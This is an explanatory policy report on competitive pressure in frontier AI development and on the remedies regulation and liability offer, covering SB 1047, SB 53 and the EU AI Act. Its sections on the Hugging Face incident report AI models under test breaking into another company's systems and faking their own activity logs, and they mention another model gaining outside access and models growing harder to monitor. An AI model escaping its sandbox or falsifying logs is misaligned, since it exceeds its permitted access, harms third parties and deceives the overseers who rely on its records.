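# Regulation and liability as remedies for the corporate AI race

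## Why competing companies cut safety, and how law could change that

In the corporate AI race, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to release stronger AI models, especially frontier models, the most capable of their time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or holding it back for a month can add expense or delay the product, and a rival that skips these precautions may win the customers. Much of the damage from a bad release would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is a standard argument for law, which can either require precautions in advance or make the company pay for the harm afterwards.

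How much law has to do depends on how strongly competition really pulls on safety decisions.

### Evidence from the companies

The clearest written evidence is a clause that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which defines dangerous AI abilities and the safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Critics objected immediately, Fortune (2025) reported.

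Under the clause, a rival's carelessness could become a reason for OpenAI to lower its own safety requirements, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI ever dropped a safeguard. The surrounding promises were loose too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company's leadership to approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a web forum, Stein-Perlman concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because the parts on safeguards don't set a level of assurance that the safeguards must reach.

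The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The framework also relies on automated tests, which could shorten a review without making it worse, so shorter reviews don't by themselves show that OpenAI cut safety.

OpenAI has not yet settled what will replace the 2025 text. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. That summer, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As of 28 September, the company was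 still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that skips this monitoring can use that computing power to build a stronger model.

A respectable opposing view is that the market already rewards safety. Customers don't want a supplier whose product leaks their data, and an accident can ruin a company's reputation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has long described his company's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Anthropic's results give this view some support. Karpf, a critic of the company, describes it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as currently winning the race, with two profitable quarters in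 a row. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders also defend competition itself, crediting it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

Companies have also held back when doing so put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item drawing on TechCrunch. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend), according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

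These delays show that the race does not settle every decision, but they lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI's followed security failures of its own. The people with most reason to believe in a race to the top no longer think it is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Executives have reasons to sound alarmed, so their statements are poor evidence of how large the danger is. The statements are better evidence that executives feel unable to slow down alone, because they are admissions about their own conduct.

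### Two companies and a market worth 100

In a hypothetical example, two companies share a market worth 100, and each can either take care or hurry. Taking care costs 10 and removes the risk of an accident. Hurrying avoids that cost but carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs the company 150 and outsiders 400. If both companies make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

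If both companies are careful, each makes 50 − 10 = 40. If both hurry, each has an expected loss of 15 and makes 50 − 15 = 35. If only one hurries, it makes 80 − 15 = 65 and its careful rival makes 20 − 10 = 10.

| One company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 40 | 10 |
| Company hurries | 65 | 35 |

A company gains 25 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore hurry and end up with 35 each, when they could have had 40 each if neither had hurried. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders do far worse, with an expected loss of 40 for each company that hurries, or 80 in all. The table does not include this loss.

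In the same example, a company would do better to be careful if customers cared so much about safety that being the only one to hurry won it 54 of the market instead of 80, or if an accident cost it more than 400 in lost business instead of 150. Reputation can therefore make companies careful, but only if customers see who is hurrying and punish it heavily, which they have least reason to do when the risks fall on strangers.

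### Why promises may not hold

An unenforceable promise to be careful would not change the payoffs in the table, even though both companies prefer the outcome in which both are careful. Each company would still gain 25 by breaking its promise, and each knows that the other would too.

A promise not to hurry is somewhat easier to keep when the choice is repeated. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and that after a single breach both hurry from then on. The company that breaks the promise gains 25 once and then loses 5 a year, because it makes 35 instead of 40. The promise holds only if each company values next year's money at five sixths (about 83%) of this year's or more. If a breach takes two years to discover, the figure rises to about 91%. A company that expects the next two or three years to decide the whole race will not be that patient, and several leading labs now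 talk as if they expect this.

Companies also have to agree on terms before they can comply with them, and Altman's company is finding agreement hard to get. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on the method. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the labs kept releasing stronger models after endorsing a slower pace. This is suggestive but hardly decisive, because nobody had named a speed and so the labs had not clearly broken a promise. New York assembly member Alex Bores, quoted by Curi and colleagues, complains more sharply that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

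The companies themselves now ask for more than promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it must, but that it cannot do the job alone and someone has to enforce commitments to formal safety bars. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that "shift incentives", as well as collective action by the labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the direction of the leading company.

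Voluntary pledges backed by penalties are a middle course between bare promises and imposed rules. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models developers who can choose whether to sign a safety pledge, with penalties only for those who sign and then break it. In short races, this arrangement led to good outcomes in all the cases studied. It depends on the penalty, which either the other signatories or an institution must be able to impose.

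### What a law has to change

In the example, a law succeeds if it makes hurrying cost more than 25 extra. A safety requirement, meaning a legal duty to take a precaution before any harm occurs, does this if the expected penalty for violating it exceeds 25. The fine must therefore exceed 50 if the regulator catches and fines half of all violations, and 250 if it catches and fines one in ten. A disclosure duty, which makes a company publish what it does about safety without setting how safe it must be, does not change the payoffs by itself. It depends on customers, investors or courts to react to what they read.

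Liability can also make care the more profitable choice. If a hurrying company must pay for all the harm it causes to others, it faces a 10% chance of paying 400. That is an expected cost of 40, more than the 25 it gains by hurrying. But if the damages it actually pays are 250 or less, the expected cost is at most 25, and hurrying remains at least as profitable as care, however strict the law is on paper.

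Coverage matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the law binds only one of the two companies, that company is careful and makes 10, while its rival hurries and makes 65. Expected outside harm falls from 80 to 40 rather than to zero. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the international version of this objection in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The example partly supports him, since the bound company loses 25 and the unbound one gains 30. But the combined total for the companies and outsiders still rises from −10 (70 for the companies less 80 in harm) to 35. Whether that improvement is reassuring depends on who the rival is and what else it gains by winning, which the example doesn't cover.

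### Rules before harm, or payment after it

In practice, fines and liability fail in different circumstances, although the example treats them as interchangeable so long as the expected cost is high enough. The economist Steven Shavell compared them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), using four factors that still structure the debate.

The choice between regulation and liability depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A regulator that knows less than the company about the risk, or about the cost of reducing it, will demand too much or too little. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own business best. This argument applies only partly to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but they cannot weigh risks they haven't noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not expect its own agents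 to get into Hugging Face.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Under liability, such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, ignores the part of any loss that exceeds what it owns. A required precaution works regardless of the company's wealth, as long as someone enforces it.

Regulation also has an advantage because companies may escape lawsuits. Victims may not sue when the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. In the example, liability for the full 400 no longer deters companies from cutting safety if victims win compensation in fewer than 62.5% of accidents. The share could easily be lower for AI-assisted cyberattacks in which a third party misuses a model and hides the traces.

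The last factor is running cost, which favors liability. Courts are slow and expensive, but they act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator must keep inspecting every company, including the careful ones.

Shavell concluded that neither tool is generally sufficient and that using both often makes sense. In the example, if a company can pay damages of only 200, liability adds an expected cost of 20, which is 5 short of the 25 needed. A fine imposed half the time then has to exceed only 10, instead of 50, to close the gap. Required precautions can therefore be lighter where liability is working, and liability still gives companies some reason to reduce risks the regulator has overlooked.

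### What formal models of the race add

The two-company example assumes that everyone knows the odds, that care removes all risk, and that the regulator makes no mistakes and costs nothing. It also leaves out other competitors, differences in skill, and the benefit to customers of getting a better product sooner. Researchers have built models that relax some of these assumptions, and a few of the results make simple advice harder to justify.

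*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

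Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays back as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4.

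Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially where risk-taking counts for more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a reason for some caution about disclosure duties, but a limited one, because a law can require companies to publish their safety practices without requiring them to reveal how capable their models are.

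*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models when regulation helps in a race to develop AI. Developers choose between a safe, slower path and an unsafe, faster one that may end in a setback, and over time they copy the choices that have worked best for others. In short races, they choose safety without regulation if the risk of a setback is high. If the risk is low, the faster path spreads and leaves the group better off, so a rule against it does harm. Regulation helps in these races only when the risk is intermediate, because the faster path then spreads even though everyone would gain from safety. In long races, developers in the model are too cautious under some conditions, and encouraging risk-taking would raise welfare.

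This is the best formal argument against regulating everything alike, but the basic model measures welfare only as the developers' own average payoff. If it also counted bystanders who stand to lose 400, the range in which regulation helps would have to widen.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), by Nataliya Balabanova and colleagues, presents a more recent model that bears on the claim that reputation is enough. It includes users, regulators and journalists as well as developers. In the model, media scrutiny could act as a soft form of regulation when users followed commentators' recommendations, but only if good investigation was inexpensive or well paid enough for someone to do it. We can't tell from these models which case the present race resembles. Han and colleagues used theory because data on the race were so hard to get, and the people building the systems still disagree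 enormously about the most important quantity, the chance that hurrying ends in a serious accident.

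## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: from required precautions to required disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required companies to take precautions before training or releasing a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mostly requires companies to publish their precautions and follow them. California can affect the race on its own because so much of the industry is based there. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

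### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have adjusted the compute thresholds as the technology changed.

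SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to publish a redacted version.

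The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026 an independent auditor with access to unredacted material had to check compliance every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement. The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

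Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the company to stop. To win a fine from a developer, the attorney general generally also had to show that the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. In a race, companies might have feared a court order more than a fine, since it could delay one company's release while its rivals kept to schedule.

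The drafters also anticipated judgment-proof companies. If a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability, a court could make its affiliates pay.

### The arguments and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The law would also have bound any rival tempted to drop those commitments. Opponents said lawmakers had no evidence of the danger. Eight California members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and some technology executives called them science fiction.

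Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, replies that in national security nobody waits for an attack before planning for one. This is a good argument for basic precautions, such as testing a model or being able to turn it off. It is a weaker argument for detailed technical standards, which somebody has to know how to write, but SB 1047 left most of those details to the companies.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and wanted the federal government to act instead. Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, and he dismissed warnings that companies would leave the state, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Leaving might not have helped companies much, since the bill defined developers by what they trained and did not mention where they were headquartered.

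Critics who worried about openly published models had a better case. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care also covered altered copies, which a company cannot recall once it has published the model.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also called for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science", a passage the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes with approval. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public false confidence. Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going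 too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom was right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. But a company knows how much it will use before training starts, when SB 1047's first duties applied, and the danger from small models is a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main disagreement seems to have been about what companies above the threshold should have to do.

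### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around their "trust, but verify" approach, as he explains in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

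These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes what safeguards the company applies and how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

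When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

Yet a company can satisfy the law with weak precautions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

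| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees whose job is to handle the risks |
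| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would at least have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law leaves this out too. Late amendments also removed the audits, as Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener to explain the late amendments, he could not recall the details.

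### Can a company's own promises slow it down?

The fine alone is too small to be a deterrent. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. At that rate, a thousand violations at the maximum fine would cost them 1% of a year's revenue. In the two-company example, the expected fine had to exceed a quarter of the whole market to be a deterrent.

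But SB 53 can still discourage a company from quietly dropping a safety promise. Suppose a company has published a promise not to release a model with a certain dangerous ability until outside testers have checked its safeguards, and a rival then launches a competing product. Without the law, the company could skip the check and say nothing. Under SB 53, it can keep the promise, or it can rewrite its framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it breaks the promise without doing so, the attorney general could sue, and a member of its safety staff could report it.

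Customers, investors and rivals are therefore more likely to find out, and sooner, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Wiener's office made a similar argument when it said SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into a "level playing field".

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a precise commitment but not for making a vague one, which gives lawyers good reason to prefer vagueness. For example, a company whose framework included a clause like OpenAI's from 2025, about adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a risky model, could lower a safeguard and still comply. OpenAI has also written a separate framework for its legal duties, which TensorFeed, a technology site, describes as the subset of its safety commitments that the law can hold it to.

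In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a new coding model without following its own published framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The group cannot sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

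The explanation is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts. Two parts cover unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but both require death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but nobody was hurt. Another part requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests losses on that scale.

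The remaining part comes closest because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and it doesn't require an injury. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's models had faked parts of their own activity logs. However, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The models were taking a cybersecurity test. A test of hacking skill probably doesn't count as one designed to make a model deceive the company running it, so the state's reading probably depends on the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably have decided that question the other way.

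SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services responds that lawmakers never meant the law to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is partly fair, but a frontier model attacking another company is not a routine cybersecurity incident.

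### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and the text passed by the California Legislature supports him on reporting. The bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by certain means, including a model acting on its own in a way no user requested, and a critical failure of the company's controls. The break-in fits both, and the definition did not require that anyone be injured. OpenAI could have argued that the event did not make a $500 million disaster demonstrably more likely, but that argument would have been awkward to make about models that had just attacked another company.

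The text of SB 1047 gives less support to the idea that the bill would have prevented the break-in. It would have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but with an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. Developers would still have had the duties that began before training, which included having a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down, and taking reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

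SB 1047's annual audit might have mattered most. After the break-in, OpenAI let two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to the company's unredacted records and a duty to identify any violations, but the audit might not have come early enough in 2026 to find the weakness.

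Wiener also says that the break-in proved the critics of 2024 wrong. That is true of those who thought models escaping control was science fiction. But the break-in didn't cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so critics can still call harm on that scale hypothetical, though that position is now harder to defend.

### Attempts to close the gap

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The monitoring requirement matters more, because SB 53 already requires large developers to address risks from internal use, and its incident form already includes a question about whether internal use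 was involved. The break-in fell outside the law mainly because it did too little harm, so extending the law to earlier stages would not have covered it without a new definition of an incident.

OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for the change. It was already paying for its new monitoring, and a legal duty would impose a similar cost on its rivals. The change could still be good policy, since a law against racing is meant to remove the advantage a company gains by skipping precautions.

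California does not appear to have amended SB 53 so far. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. An executive order cannot change SB 53's definitions or its fines. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

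Newsom also signed two laws on independent auditors in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating organizations that assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California would be creating a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

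Neither law restores what SB 1047 would have required. The SB 813 framework is voluntary, according to a release from the California State Senate. Companies in a hurry can skip outside assessments, so SB 813 changes the race only if customers or insurers start to insist on them. It could still give California the competent auditors that a later mandate would need.

### Other states and the case for one federal rule

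New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but their terms differ. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assesses SB 53 in more detail. It defends the law as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. On this view, the law mainly produces evidence, which can justify stricter rules later. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert report on which SB 53 drew, so this is a friendly review. Even so, it concludes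 that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The second recommendation matters because SB 53, though meant to gather evidence, did not require a report on the most important incident of its first year.

Opponents of state laws want preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state rules would cause friction and duplication, and that national rules would better serve competitiveness and security. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still thinks federal regulation is better. A federal agency would have the advantage in expertise and reach, since it could draw on classified knowledge of weapons and apply one standard to every American developer. The complaint about a patchwork is weaker while the three states' laws are so similar,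 though it would get stronger if all fifty states wrote their own.

The usual reply is that there is no comprehensive federal law to replace the state ones, so preemption now would only remove duties from companies in a race. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) called it a threat to laws that protect the public. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* pointed out that only Congress has the authority to override state laws. The companies have sent mixed signals about what they would accept instead. In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. At the end of that month, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation, according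 to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's, provided that the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. This exception covers only incident reports, so California would still require companies' safety frameworks and reports on new models unless Congress overrode the law.

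## The EU AI Act and the US federal bills: regulators that could stop a model

SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the state cannot use that law to take a model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had that power since August 2026 under the EU AI Act. Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would create a federal regulator with similar powers.

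### What the AI Act requires of model makers

Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. The duties in these articles took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before then.

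Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Openly published models are exempt from some of these duties, which mainly require disclosure and do little about the race.

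The Act places heavier duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller but unusually capable model as posing that risk. The power to designate smaller models partly answers Newsom's complaint that a law based on size overlooks dangerous small models.

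The company must then do four more things under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

These are safety requirements, so a company cannot comply just by publishing an account of weak precautions, as it can under SB 53. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain.

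### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in those details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to define in advance how much risk it will accept. It must consider at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It normally brings in outside evaluators, sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

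The company still writes its own definition of "acceptable", so its lawyers have the same reason to prefer vague wording as they do under SB 53. Under the AI Act, however, the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, while California officials decided that SB 53 required no report.

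Signing the Code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must prove compliance by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, so refusing mostly changed how it has to prove compliance.

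### From a question to a fine

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the Commission can first request information and can fine a company just for refusing to answer. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and demand the necessary access. It can then tell the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

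Todd estimated OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion. The maximum fines, at 3% of revenue, would then total $3 billion, far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. But in the two-company example, a company with revenue of 50 would be fined at most 1.5 and would gain 25 by hurrying. Losing the European market would be a much greater threat. Even if a ban there were certain, though, it would outweigh the gain from hurrying alone only if the company made more than about 31% of its sales in Europe.

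The Commission has used only the first of these powers. In August it questioned some developers of the most advanced models about how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, Euractiv reported. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organizations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports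 that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

No restriction or fine had followed by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, adds that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

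The Commission may lack the staff to go much further quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to investigate one company closely, but hardly enough to check every frontier developer's claims as each new model appears.

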